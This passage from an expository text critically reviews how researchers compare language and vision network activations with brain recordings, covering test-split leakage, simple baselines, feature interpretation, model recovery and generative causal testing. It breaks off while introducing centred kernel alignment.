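As with two brain zones, good predictions alone show only that a network layer and a brain region share information. The regression can flip, rescale or mix the layer's units to improve the fit, and it doesn't test whether later layers use the information as later brain regions do.

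### A benchmark for 43 language models

The most influential case for shared computation in language came from Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*. They compared 43 language models, from simple word embeddings to transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2. The brain recordings came from three earlier experiments:

- Passages: ten people read short texts in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time.
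- Sentences: five people with implanted electrodes read 52 sentences of eight words each, one word at a time.
- Stories: five people listened to eight stories in a scanner.

The "brain score" of a model is its predictivity divided by the noise ceiling, averaged over zones and participants. For each model, the researchers reported the layer with the highest score. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, scored close to 100% on the passages and sentences but 32% on the stories. The noise ceilings were low, 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. A score of 100% on the sentences therefore means a raw correlation of 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variance in the recordings.

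Models that better predicted the next word had higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.44, while performance on other language tasks did not predict brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence for their main conclusion, that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain". Untrained networks with random weights also scored well above chance, so the researchers inferred that a network's architecture contributes substantially to its match with the brain.

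Even a reliable correlation across models would not settle the causal question. The 43 models differed in size, architecture and training data, and nobody varied how well they predicted words while holding the rest constant. A network probably has to pick up grammar and topic to predict words well, but a brain region could respond to both without predicting anything.

### How shuffled test data leak through time

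Schrimpf and colleagues chose their test items at random, so a sentence could be in the test data while its neighbours from the same passage were in the training data. This is a problem because brain responses close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the stimulus.

Suppose a slow fluctuation raises or lowers the responses to all four sentences in a passage by the same amount. The fluctuation has a variance of 1 across passages, and each response also has independent noise with a variance of 3. A regression given only each sentence's passage label can average the three training responses to predict the fourth. The prediction and the held-out response will correlate at 1/√(2 × 4), or about 0.35, although the regression has no information about the words. If the researcher holds out whole passages instead, the correlation is zero.

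Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, built a model of this kind for all three datasets. They gave every item its own feature, then blurred the features within each passage, sentence or story, so neighbouring items had similar vectors and items from different passages had nothing in common. With shuffled test data, this model predicted the recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. It passed a test that only a system processing language was supposed to pass, as did the sound recording that seemed to predict upcoming words.

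To find out how much of GPT-2 XL's success the simple model could account for, they calculated

Ω = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(simple)) / R²(network)

where R² is the share of variance that a model explains in held-out data. If the network explains 10% of the variance, the simple model 9% and both together 11%, the network adds 2 points and Ω is 80%. With shuffled test data, Ω was over 80% for the passages, over 50% for the sentences and nearly 100% for the stories. Some of this shared variance may still come from language, because sentences in the same passage also have similar content.

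When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, sentences and stories, the simple model's predictivity necessarily fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's predictivity also fell but stayed significantly higher. In the passage data, the 48 layers' scores with shuffled splits correlated negatively with their scores on held-out passages (between −0.60 and −0.86), so a researcher who used shuffled data to pick the best layer would tend to pick one of the worst at predicting held-out passages.

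The link between next-word prediction and brain scores was not robust either. Among the 34 models that take context into account, it was not significant in any of the three datasets. It was significant only when the researchers included two static embeddings, such as GloVe, which had low brain scores and predicted words poorly.

Many researchers represent a sentence by the activations at its last token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), which in the passage data is always a full stop. This method had also favoured networks that read from left to right, as GPT-2 does, over those that use context from both sides. With it, left-to-right transformers did significantly better in 51% of comparisons on the passages, even without the leak. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed over all the tokens instead, the figure was below 10%.

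### Position and word rate

Hadidi and colleagues then tested a baseline that uses only an item's position in the text and, for the passages and stories, its word count. In the passage data, four numbers represent a sentence's position and one represents its length. The baseline predicted the sentence recordings about as well as the networks did, and it predicted the story recordings better. On the passages it only matched the static embeddings, so the researchers combined it with GloVe there.

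These baselines accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passage data, over 80% in the sentence data and nearly 100% in the story data. The last figure is unstable because GPT-2 XL explained almost none of the variance in the story data. Adding GPT-2 XL to the baselines significantly improved predictions in about 3.4% of voxels for the passages, 4.7% of electrodes for the sentences and none of the 60 regions for the stories. Three other language models gave similar results.

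In every dataset, position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of the variance explained by an untrained GPT-2 XL. This removes these datasets' apparent support for the claim about architecture. An untrained GPT-2 still adds a position vector to each token, and the sum of a sentence's token vectors depends on the number of tokens. Random weights can pass on both kinds of information without processing language.

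It is harder to say what the results mean for trained networks. In the sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and the original study linked this rise to the construction of meaning. The causal graph could then be

position → meaning built up so far → activity

Position would predict the activity even though the zone responds to meaning. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these possibilities. They also point out that large networks are at a disadvantage when data are scarce and noisy. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 features per layer, while the three datasets have between 243 and 1,317 data points per zone in each experiment. Their results show that these recordings can't distinguish a trained network's features from much simpler ones, which leaves open whether the brain uses features like the network's.

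### Larger datasets and stricter controls

In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the podcast study on next-word prediction, responded to an earlier draft of this critique. He agreed that researchers should basically never shuffle such data, but feared that readers would dismiss encoding models altogether. Many laboratories had held out continuous stretches or whole stories all along. Some of them also found that networks that predicted words better also predicted brain activity better. One such study used fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95.

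Nastase also called the three datasets odd. They are small, and two use isolated sentences or short passages instead of natural stories. The analyses cover only brain regions that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. These regions may be highly active during any sentence, which would leave little variation for a language model to predict and might favour simple baselines.

The published version of the critique limits its conclusions to the three datasets. It reviews 28 studies that used other recordings and finds only one with shuffled test data. It describes the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive.

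Stricter controls reduce the evidence but don't eliminate it. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) found that none of 146 combined comparisons passed L-PACT, a protocol that requires a network to beat its controls on several tests at once. This single-author analysis reused derived data, and many of its comparisons had few independent recordings, so it can't support a general negative conclusion.

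In a later analysis, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, Jia (2026) considered prediction separately. The real network beat both a low-level baseline and the best of several controls in 67 of 432 combinations of dataset, network, layer and measure. The controls included random features with the same autocorrelation and the network's own activations shifted in time. Comparing the network with the best of several noisy controls is a strict test, but the combinations share recordings, so the 67 successes are far from independent.

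Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found correlations with fMRI responses only for networks trained on human language, which position alone would not explain. But the correlations also depended on the networks having positional encoding, so position may still contribute to them.

### What carries the remaining prediction

A network layer has thousands of dimensions, and a brain score does not show which of them matter. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, looked for the smallest part of a layer that predicts the brain as well as the whole layer does. They fitted a regression with all the dimensions, found the few directions along which its predictions varied most, and refitted the regression with only those. They then increased the number of directions until the predictions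 stopped improving.

Between 1% and 3% of the dimensions were enough, which in GPT-2 XL would be 16 to 48 out of 1,600. This was true for a podcast, a film and a set of stories, tested on held-out continuous stretches or whole stories. Directions found in one group of people also worked for a person outside the group. Doing as well with the directions along which the activations vary most generally took hundreds of them.

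The small number is not by itself evidence of a shared way of processing language, since one of the six networks was an untrained GPT-2. Paris and Finn also note that brain recordings may be too coarse to reveal more than a few dozen dimensions. Sentence position was easier to read from the useful directions than from the same number of highest-variance directions. The loudness of the speech was also easier to read from the useful directions, although the networks had received only a transcript. The regression had probably kept features of the text that correlate with loudness, and Paris and Finn warn that successful prediction doesn't identify the causal feature.

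In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) tried to name the useful features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers can often label such a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Their autoencoder turned the 2,304 dimensions of a layer in Google's Gemma 2 into about 32,000 features.

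Eight people had heard 200 sentences three times each in a high-resolution scanner. In the first set of voxels that Lepori and colleagues analysed, an average of 18 features per voxel predicted the responses nearly as well as the whole layer. They also did better than a control that used activations from mismatched sentences. For voxels that respond more strongly to abstract sentences, the regressions almost always included a feature for places and scenery, with a negative weight.

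The researchers also included surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words of a sentence are. Adding the network's features to surprisal improved predictions in the temporal language regions, but not significantly in the middle frontal gyrus. A good brain score in the middle frontal gyrus may therefore reflect little more than how hard a sentence is to process.

The regressions disproportionately selected the 128 most general features, which describe broad properties of text and make up only 0.4% of the total. One of the two features selected most often measured the number of tokens in a sentence. All the sentences had the same number of words, so a high count meant that a sentence contained rare words, which Gemma splits into pieces. Unlike "layer 12 of Gemma", a label such as "number of tokens" identifies a specific property that researchers can vary in an experiment.

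Lepori and colleagues found that features chosen for a voxel in one language region predicted voxels in other regions about as well as they predicted other voxels in the same region. In contrast, *Back to the Feature*, which used ECoG recordings and a spoken story, found distinct sets of features for a temporal and a frontal region. Both may be right, since the recording methods and texts differ, but whether researchers find shared features depends on how they record the regions.

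### Recovering a known network

Researchers often compare the brain scores of several networks and treat the highest-scoring one as the best model of the brain. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this reasoning on a case where they knew the right answer. They used judgements instead of brain recordings because the noise in judgements is easier to simulate.

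In the original experiment, people saw three photographs at a time and chose the odd one out. Avitan and Golan took 20 vision networks and fitted a matrix for each, which could reweight and mix its activations to match 4.5 million human choices. If S_ab is the similarity of images a and b after this transformation, the probability that a is the odd one out is

P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / (exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T))

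Image a is therefore the likely choice when b and c are similar to each other. The setting T controls how random the choices are, and the researchers adjusted it until each network's choices were as variable as people's.

They then let one network generate artificial choices and fitted all 20 networks to these from scratch, as if the choices came from people. The network that generated the data should have predicted choices about new images best. Guessing would identify it 5% of the time. The method identified it in less than 20% of simulations with a few thousand training trials, and in less than half with about 100,000, a typical size for a small experiment. Even with 4.2 million trials, the rate stayed below 80%.

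The mistakes were systematic. One network, a version of CLIP (which OpenAI trained to match images with captions), was often the best match for data that another network had generated. Giving every network the same number of features did not help. The networks whose internal similarities had changed most to fit the human choices were among the hardest to identify, which suggests that the fitted matrix had removed some of the differences between networks. If one network's activations are an invertible linear transformation of another's, fitting an unrestricted matrix to each network can make their predictions identical.

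Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify, but it made all the networks worse at predicting human choices. A researcher who chooses the fitting method that gives the best predictions will therefore tend to choose one that is bad at telling networks apart.

The exact rates depend on the candidates. With 30 networks instead of 20, the method identified the right one about 70% of the time. Avitan and Golan caution that the problem could be more or less severe with brain recordings. Their test was easier than a real study in one respect, because the candidates always included the network that generated the data, and no artificial network generates a brain recording.

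Comparing several brain regions at once can reveal differences between networks that a single score hides. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling et al., 2026) found that vision networks that fitted a region equally well differed sharply in whether they reproduced the pattern of similarities between regions. This is a more demanding test of how well the responses match, but it still does not show what the network or the brain does with the information.

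### Silencing the units that predict a face region

The choice of regression can also change which units within a single network seem to matter. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle showed this in *Representation with a capital ‘R’* using AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. They used one of its layers, which has 4,096 units, to predict the average response of a person's fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces.

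They fitted a ridge regression and a lasso regression to the responses to 1,000 photographs. Ridge regression spreads weight over many units, while lasso regression penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. Here the lasso was also not allowed negative weights. The two regressions predicted responses to another 1,000 photographs about equally well.

For each regression, the researchers then took the 1% of units with the largest weights (41 units) and set their outputs to zero. Without retraining AlexNet, they measured how much its accuracy fell in each category. The two patterns of accuracy loss had a correlation of only 0.149. Silencing the lasso units reduced accuracy in categories such as trombones and balance beams, whose pictures often include faces. When the researchers silenced the ridge units, the worst-affected categories included container ships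 and poles.

Suppose two units in a network, u₁ and u₂, respond identically to every picture, but the next layer uses only u₁. A regression that puts all its weight on u₁ makes exactly the same predictions about the brain as one that puts all its weight on u₂. Yet only silencing u₁ changes the network's output. We therefore can't tell from response data, however much we collect, which unit has the same role as the brain region.

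Prince and colleagues write "Representation", with a capital R, for information that a system uses rather than merely contains. Their experiment distinguishes having the same information as a brain region from playing the same role. They kept AlexNet the same throughout and changed only the regression that linked it to the brain. Anyone who claims that "this layer does what the face area does" therefore needs to specify which units they mean and what happens when those units are silenced.

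The study used one participant, one layer and one region's average response, so the figure of 0.149 may not apply elsewhere. With 4,096 units and only 1,000 training pictures, many sets of weights can fit about equally well, and more pictures might narrow the choice. The study also lacks a baseline comparison between two ridge regressions fitted to different photographs. If those also led to different damage, some of the disagreement would come from unstable weights and not from the type of regression. Ridge regression also spreads its weight across many units, so its top 41 units probably contribute a smaller share of the prediction than the lasso regression's top 41.

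The lasso result looks more like what one would expect from the face area, because damage there can impair face perception. But AlexNet has no face category, and a few examples such as trombones are weak evidence. A direct test of whether the units play the same role as the face area would compare the network's errors on a face task with those of people or animals whose face area had been experimentally disturbed. Setting units to zero can also put a network into a state that no picture would produce. Interchange interventions reduce this problem by using activations from another input.

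## Stimuli written to drive one region and not another

An encoding model can also predict responses to new stimuli. Researchers can search through millions of these, choose the ones with the most extreme predictions and test them in a scanner. They can also look for a stimulus that should activate one region and not another. In the earlier example, a loud but cheerful scene should activate the loudness zone but not the fear zone.

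### Sentences that raise or lower activity

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions that respond much more to language than to other input. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers averaged activity across the left-hemisphere network and the five people, then fitted a ridge regression to predict this average from GPT-2 XL's activations. On held-out sentences, the predictivity was 0.38, with a noise ceiling of 0.56.

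They then used the model to predict responses to about 1.8 million sentences from nine text collections. They picked the 250 sentences with the highest predictions, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch". Three new people read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Compared with the original sentences, the response was 85.7% higher for the first group and 97.5% lower for the second. When four other people read the sentences in blocks of a single type, the differences were smaller (12.9% higher and 56.6% lower), possibly because odd sentences have less effect when several come in a row.

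This test is harder than the usual one because both the people and the sentences were new, and many predictions lay outside the range of the training data. The researchers also intervened by deciding who read which sentences and when, so the difference in activity was caused by the sentences. Tuckute and colleagues call this "causal control", meaning the use of a model's quantitative predictions to change activity in a chosen target.

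Controlling a region in this sense does not show which property it responds to. In the earlier example of correlated properties, a zone responded only to X₁, but the researcher's model used X₂, which had a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. If the researcher searches the same pool for stimuli in which X₂ is 2, X₁ will average 1.6 in those stimuli, and so will the zone's activity. The model would therefore control the zone well even though X₂ has no effect on it.

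The chosen sentences differed from ordinary ones in many ways. Tuckute and colleagues collected ratings of ten properties and used GPT-2 XL to calculate an eleventh, the sentence's probability. Among the original 1,000 sentences, the response was higher for those that were less probable (a correlation of −0.30), less grammatical (−0.35), harder to picture (−0.30) and judged less common (−0.41). But some of these properties are correlated with each other. For example, sentences about physical objects produced lower responses, but they were also easier to picture (a correlation of 0.75 between the two ratings). The researchers suggest that the lower responses may be due to ease of picturing. Testing this would require hard-to-picture sentences about objects and easy-to-picture sentences without objects.

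### From a model to a phrase, and from a phrase to a story

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, put the property into words before testing it. Their method has five steps:

1. Fit encoding models to each voxel. The researchers reused the podcast recordings of three people from the scaling-laws study, with features from two language models, LLaMA and OPT.
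2. Find the phrases of one to three words for which the LLaMA-based model predicts the highest response.
3. Summarize them. GPT-4 received 30 of the top 50 phrases and proposed common themes, such as "food preparation". It then wrote new phrases for each theme, and the researchers kept the theme whose phrases gave the highest predicted response.
4. Generate a story from the summaries. GPT-4 wrote one paragraph for each voxel, with that voxel's theme as the main topic.
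5. Scan the same people again while they read the story, and compare each voxel's average response during its own paragraph with its average during the others.

The researchers tested 17 voxels in each of three people. Of these 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to the paragraph written for them, compared with about half expected by chance. The average rise was 0.198 standard deviations of the voxel's signal. The researchers estimate that, for most voxels, the method could have raised the response by at most about 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations.

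This ceiling is a rough estimate. The researchers took the encoding model's own predictions, capped the extreme ones and scaled the result to allow for noise and the model's errors. They give figures for every voxel for one person. The average rise of 0.26 was 49% of the ceiling when predictions were capped at two standard deviations, but 32% when they were capped at four. A voxel with the theme "birthdays" exceeded its ceiling.

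The success rate does not apply to the whole cortex either. Antonello and colleagues tested only voxels that their models predicted well, and favoured those with a high "stability score", meaning that the LLaMA-based and OPT-based models made similar predictions about which phrases would activate the voxel. They also generated eight stories per person and used only the best two or six.

A wider search in the prefrontal cortex had mixed results. The researchers defined small candidate regions in this area and kept those with stable explanations, 73 in one person and 128 in another. Of these, 47 and 21 respectively responded significantly to stories about their themes, which included dialogue, clock times and measurements. The candidate regions must have overlapped heavily, so these are not separate discoveries. The first person's original 582 candidates averaged 1,019 voxels each, which without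 overlap would add up to about ten litres of tissue.

Antonello and colleagues conclude that most of the failures come from the encoding models, even though these had predicted responses to ordinary stories well. The paragraphs matched their themes, and the models predicted that they would work. In the participant whose results are reported for every voxel, the model predicted that the paragraph about surprise would raise its voxel's response by 1.38 standard deviations, but the response fell by 0.14. For hair and clothing, the model predicted a rise of 1.30, but the response fell by 0.10. Single voxels are noisy, so some failures may be due to chance. Voxels with higher stability scores responded more strongly to their paragraphs.

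Even when a paragraph raises a voxel's activity, its theme may describe only part of what the voxel responds to. Encoding models that used the answer to a single yes-or-no question about the text predicted activity about half as well as the full models. When the researchers tried two themes for the same voxel, usually only one raised its activity. They accept that a voxel may respond to several things, and that another encoding model might give a different but equally valid explanation.

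### Three regions that respond to places

Researchers can use the same method to look for differences between regions. The retrosplenial cortex, the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area all respond to places. When Antonello and colleagues wrote paragraphs for each region separately, every paragraph activated all three.

They then searched for explanations that should activate one region while suppressing the other two. For one person, the search returned location names for the retrosplenial cortex, unappetizing foods for the parahippocampal place area, and spatial positioning and directions for the occipital place area. Names and directions often occur together in ordinary stories, so the researchers told GPT-4 to avoid specific names, such as "New York", in the paragraphs about directions and food.

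In the scanner, location names raised activity in the retrosplenial cortex more than in the other two regions, and unappetizing foods did the same for the parahippocampal place area, as expected from the first two explanations. But directions activated all three regions. In a second person, the researchers activated each of the three regions selectively.

The three regions were teased apart in only one of these two people, though *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*, Microsoft Research's summary for a general audience, describes them as "teased" apart without qualification.

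A stimulus can raise the response of one region more than another even when both respond to the same property, because one may respond to it more strongly. But a difference in strength can't explain why names raised the response more in the retrosplenial cortex while food raised it more in the parahippocampal place area. The two regions must differ in what they respond to, at least in these people.

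The stimuli that separate two regions may reveal little about what either region does, because the search selects for whatever distinguishes a region from its neighbours, which may be a minor part of its activity. For example, the parahippocampal place area responds to scenes and settings as well as to unappetizing food, so its response to the food doesn't show that it represents unappetizing food.

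### Searching for a difference between language regions

A single stimulus that separates two regions is enough to show that they respond differently, but showing that they respond in the same way would require ruling out every such stimulus. Toneva and colleagues base their conclusion that two zones respond mostly alike on films that were not chosen to separate those zones.

Antonello and colleagues propose an adversarial test, in which the researcher searches for a stimulus that would disprove the claim that two regions process stimuli in the same way. If the search would very probably have found such a stimulus had one existed, failing to find one is evidence that the regions are similar.

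They applied this to the language network because some neuroscientists claim that its regions all function the same way. In each of two people, they located five language regions with a standard test. For each region, they generated stories to activate it while keeping the response of the other four low, as they had done for the place regions. They found no story that could drive one region while suppressing the average response of the others.

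Antonello and colleagues also listed how much each theme in the whole set raised each region's activity, then calculated the cosine similarity between the regions' lists. On average, the language regions were more similar to each other than 94% of randomly chosen pairs of regions of similar size in one person, and 99% in the other. They conclude that the results strongly support the idea that the language network is functionally homogeneous.

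The strength of this support depends on how likely the search was to find a real difference. In the place regions, it succeeded in five of six attempts across the two people, which gives a rough estimate of that chance. Suppose the search detects five out of six real differences and wrongly reports a difference in 1 of 20 cases where there is none. A failed search then multiplies the odds that the regions are the same by 0.95 ÷ (1/6), or about 5.7. If it detects only one in five real differences, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.2, so the failure provides very little support.

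The search is probably less sensitive for language regions. It starts from phrases of at most three words, which contain little grammar, so it could easily miss the difference between a zone that responds to complicated grammar and one that responds to abstract meaning. It could also miss differences that the encoding models had not learned, or timing differences too fast for fMRI to detect.

The comparison with random pairs shows that the language regions are unusually similar, not that they are the same. In the first person, 6% of random pairs were at least as similar as the average pair of language regions. The researchers also measured all the regions in the same scans, so a person who paid more attention to some paragraphs might have had higher activity throughout the language network during those paragraphs. This would make the regions look alike even if they responded to different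 properties. Random pairs only partly control for this, because many lie outside the language network. The responses also differed considerably between the two people.

Tuckute and colleagues had reported similar evidence from single sentences. Across 1,500 sentences, the correlations between five language regions ranged from 0.47 to 0.77. Noise lowers such correlations, so the regions may respond identically or may really differ. The researchers suggested searching for sentences that drive some regions but not others, much as Antonello and colleagues did with stories.

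Even a perfect search that found no difference would only show that the regions have the same response, not the same role.

### Editing one concept out of a picture

A researcher can edit one part of a picture and leave most of the rest unchanged. In *From Activation to Causality*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) built an automated system around such edits and used it to look for the voxels that represent each of 260 visual concepts, such as faces, tools and handwritten text.

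The usual approach is to find the voxels that respond most strongly to pictures of a concept. But if pictures of surfing activate a region, it may be responding to water, people or body poses. For each concept, the system, called BrainTRACE, therefore generates three kinds of picture:

- Pictures that show the concept.
- Pictures of related things without the concept. For a person surfing, these might show a beach, a wave or a man fishing.
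- Edited versions of the first group, in which an image model removes or replaces the concept and keeps the rest. A sign with text, for example, becomes the same sign with shapes.

A vision-language model checks whether the concept is present, and an encoding model predicts each voxel's response. The encoding model was fitted to recordings of people who each saw about 10,000 photographs.

BrainTRACE then gives each voxel a specificity score, which measures how much more strongly it responds to the concept than to the hardest alternatives. These are the ten related pictures with the highest predicted response and, for each original picture, the edit with the highest predicted response. In one person, 73.4% of the regions that an activation-based method had found for the 260 concepts failed this test. When Golbari and colleagues chose the regions by specificity score and withheld concepts with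 a negative score, the failure rate fell to 23%.

The figure of 73.4% depends on how strict the test is. Suppose a voxel's responses to pictures of a concept average 1, and its responses to 90 related pictures average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ten highest responses to the related pictures will average about 1.7, so the voxel scores −0.7 and fails, although it responds much more to the concept on average. A failed test therefore means that some related pictures activate the region at least as much as typical pictures of the concept do, but the concept may still have an effect.

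A more serious limitation is that Golbari and colleagues did not show the edited pictures to anyone in a scanner, and calculated the scores for edits entirely from predicted responses. Editing a picture changes the encoding model's input, so it shows what affects the model's output. Take again the model that predicts a zone's activity as 0.8X₂ when the zone responds only to X₁. If we edit a stimulus so that X₂ falls from 1 to 0, the prediction falls by 0.8 but the zone's real activity stays the same. If we edit X₁ instead, the real activity changes but the prediction does not. Scores based on these predictions would therefore lead us to conclude, wrongly, that the zone responds to X₂ and not to X₁.

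Some of the tests did use real recordings. Golbari and colleagues searched the photographs that people had seen in the scanner for examples of each concept and of related things. For the 50 best concepts, the specificity score on these measured responses was 0.71 with BrainTRACE and 0.27 with the activation-based method. This is evidence that the chosen regions distinguish a concept from similar ones, but the photographs differ in many ways besides the concept, so this test lacks the control that edits provide.

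A high score on the edits also did not guarantee high specificity in the recordings. When the researchers chose regions by edit scores alone, they got the highest edit score of any method, 1.42, but a measured specificity of only 0.21, slightly below that of the activation-based method. BrainTRACE did better partly because it also used some of the measured responses to choose its regions, then tested those regions on other responses.

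In a separate significance test of 260 cases, 173 passed when tested on predicted responses to related pictures, 101 on edits, and 47 on measured responses to related photographs. Golbari and colleagues note that the recordings contain few photographs for many of the concepts, so a concept that did not pass may still have a region of its own. For such cases, BrainTRACE proposes new pictures that researchers could show to people in a scanner.

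The regions that BrainTRACE finds for broad concepts agree with earlier brain research. Of the 100 top-ranked voxels for each category, the share that lay in the known regions for that category was 99% for bodies, 99% for words, 90% for faces and 74% for places. This supports the method for broad categories, but not necessarily for finer distinctions, such as between logos and handwritten text.

An earlier version of the paper called the system BrainCause and had the phrase "Discovery of Causal Visual Representations" in its title. The newer version renames the "causal scores" to "specificity scores". The new name fits the evidence better because the scores measure how selective a predicted response is, not what causes the real response.

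### Does a generated story change only the named property?

Generative causal testing does measure real brains, but its stories are less controlled than edited pictures. A paragraph about preparing food probably also contains more hand movements, household objects and concrete nouns than a paragraph about emotions. In the causal graph, the instruction to GPT-4 is a common cause of all these properties:

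named topic ← instruction → other properties

If a voxel's activity rises, the instruction had an effect, but it may have worked through the text's other properties. Microsoft Research calls the experiment a "genuine causal test", and it is one for the effect of the instruction. Antonello and colleagues similarly describe the explanation behind each paragraph as the treatment, though they add that the design may not fully meet the assumptions of standard causal frameworks.

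The researchers checked each paragraph by having a language model estimate what share of its three-word phrases fitted the theme. This confirms that the theme was present but not that everything else stayed the same. The instructions also asked GPT-4 to include key phrases from the encoding model, so each paragraph tested those phrases as well as the theme. To see how much this mattered, the researchers looked at other voxels with the same theme, whose own phrases GPT-4 had not received. Activity in these voxels rose by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 in the targeted voxels. Most of the effect therefore does not depend on phrases chosen for a particular voxel.

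In another experiment, the researchers chose pairs of voxels with unrelated themes and had GPT-4 write paragraphs about one theme, then both, then the other. They could generally activate the two voxels separately or together. This result is evidence against explanations that depend on one particular context, because a voxel that responds to food should do so whatever else the paragraph is about. The voxel could still be responding to something that accompanies food in every context, such as hand movements.

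The most direct remedy is to exclude the competing property. In a further experiment, GPT-4 wrote about relationships without dialogue or introspection, which often accompany them in natural stories. Separating such themes produced more varied patterns of activity across the cortex. The researchers suggest that the method could therefore help to interpret studies that use natural stories.

But excluding a property works only if someone has thought of it and the language model follows the instruction. In BrainTRACE, pictures that were supposed to contain no sky sometimes still showed large areas of it, even though a second model had checked them.

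Antonello and colleagues doubt that any part of the cortex is specific to birthdays and suggest that the "birthdays" voxel may respond to social gatherings. Paragraphs about birthday parties can't separate the two explanations because they include both a birthday and a gathering. A better test could vary the two independently, using four paragraphs that otherwise differ as little as possible: a birthday party, a birthday spent alone, a party on another occasion and an ordinary day alone. If only gatherings matter, the response will be high for both parties and low for both days alone. Scanning people while they read all four would test the brain's response, not only the encoding model's.

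## The two-region test applied to layers of neural networks

Comparing two layers of an artificial network should be easier than comparing two brain regions, because a researcher can read every unit of the network exactly. Toneva and colleagues designed the test with zone generalization and zone residuals for brains and did not try it on layers, so this application is not theirs. Most of the test's assumptions either hold trivially in a network or fail, which leaves only a similarity index, a number that compares two sets of activations recorded on the same inputs.

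### From brain regions to layers

The first step of the test is to check whether the stimulus affects both regions. In people, this check depends on the experiment and the recording. In a network, each layer is a function of the input, and once the researcher fixes any random numbers, only the input can change the layer's activity. The input therefore causes the activity of every layer that is not constant, even in an untrained network with random weights, so the researcher can't learn what a layer does from this check.

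Zone generalization also loses its purpose in a network. In a brain, the encoding model separates the response to the stimulus from noise that two zones share. A layer's exact encoding model is the part of the network before it, so the model's predictions are the layer's activations. For two units, zone generalization is then the correlation between their activations, which would be called functional connectivity in a brain. A researcher could still fit a model with a few chosen features, such as labels for the objects in a picture, but the result would apply only to those features.

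Zone residuals depend on noise differently, because they measure how reliably leftover activity recurs. If we run a network twice on the same inputs, all the leftover activity recurs, however small it is. Zone residuals are therefore 1 for any two units unless one is an exact linear copy of the other. The test could then return only conclusions A and D, which both mean that the units respond at least partly differently.

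The size of the leftover is more informative than its reliability, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a unit's activity x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A unit in the next layer outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, like the rectified linear units (ReLUs) in many networks. A linear regression from the first unit to the second leaves 27% of the variance unexplained. The input drives all of this leftover, but none of it is new information, because x completely determines the second unit's activity. It arises only because a straight line can't fit the bend in the function.

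Separately trained copies of a network could stand in for participants. Participants share only the film, but copies that start from different random weights also share an architecture, a training set and an objective. If a leftover recurs across copies, either training reproduces it or the architecture produces it without any training.

Details of the training can affect whether two runs of the same network represent inputs in the same way. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed linear autoencoders, simple networks that learn to reconstruct their input. Under an idealized form of gradient descent, the initial weights permanently affect how far apart the hidden layer places different inputs, so these distances differ between runs however much data the networks receive. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes the distances match across runs on the same data.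 The paper also tested trained networks outside the conditions of its theorems, and the results contradicted several of its predictions, so the finding may not carry over to large networks.

A later layer may also match an earlier one because it passes on the earlier layer's signal. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector it received. If the vector has a variance of 1 along some direction and the layer adds an independent contribution with a variance of 0.04, the activity along that direction before the layer correlates at 0.98 with the activity after it. Yet the small contribution could determine the network's answer.

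Finally, Toneva and colleagues compare zones whose activity is a single number, while a layer's activity is a vector. Copies of a network have their units in different orders, so unit 17 in one copy has no particular relation to unit 17 in another. The signs of activations are also arbitrary, unlike the difference between on-centre and off-centre cells. If we reverse the sign of every activation in a layer and of every weight that reads from it, the next layer receives exactly the same input. Two layers with opposite signs may therefore differ only in a convention that doesn't affect the rest of the network. A researcher has to decide which differences count before comparing layers.

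### Linear prediction and centred kernel alignment

Let X and Y be tables of activations from two layers, with one row per input and one column per unit, and with each column shifted to have a mean of zero. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) compare several indices for such tables. The one closest to an encoding model predicts every unit of X as a weighted sum of the units of Y:

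R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Here B holds the weights, and R² is the share of the variance in X that Y explains. The index depends on the direction of the prediction. If Y contains three independent features of equal variance and X contains two of them, Y predicts X perfectly, but X explains only two thirds of the variance in Y.

Linear prediction ignores any reversible linear change to the predicting layer, including rotations, sign changes and stretching some directions more than others. This seems reasonable because the next layer's weights could undo any such change, but Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity index that ignores all these changes gives the same score to every layer with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. A layer with 4,096 units, for example, can typically fit any set of responses to 1,000 pictures. Testing on held-out pictures avoids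 this automatic success, although the regression can still magnify directions that hardly vary in the original layer.

Kornblith and colleagues prefer centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its linear form is

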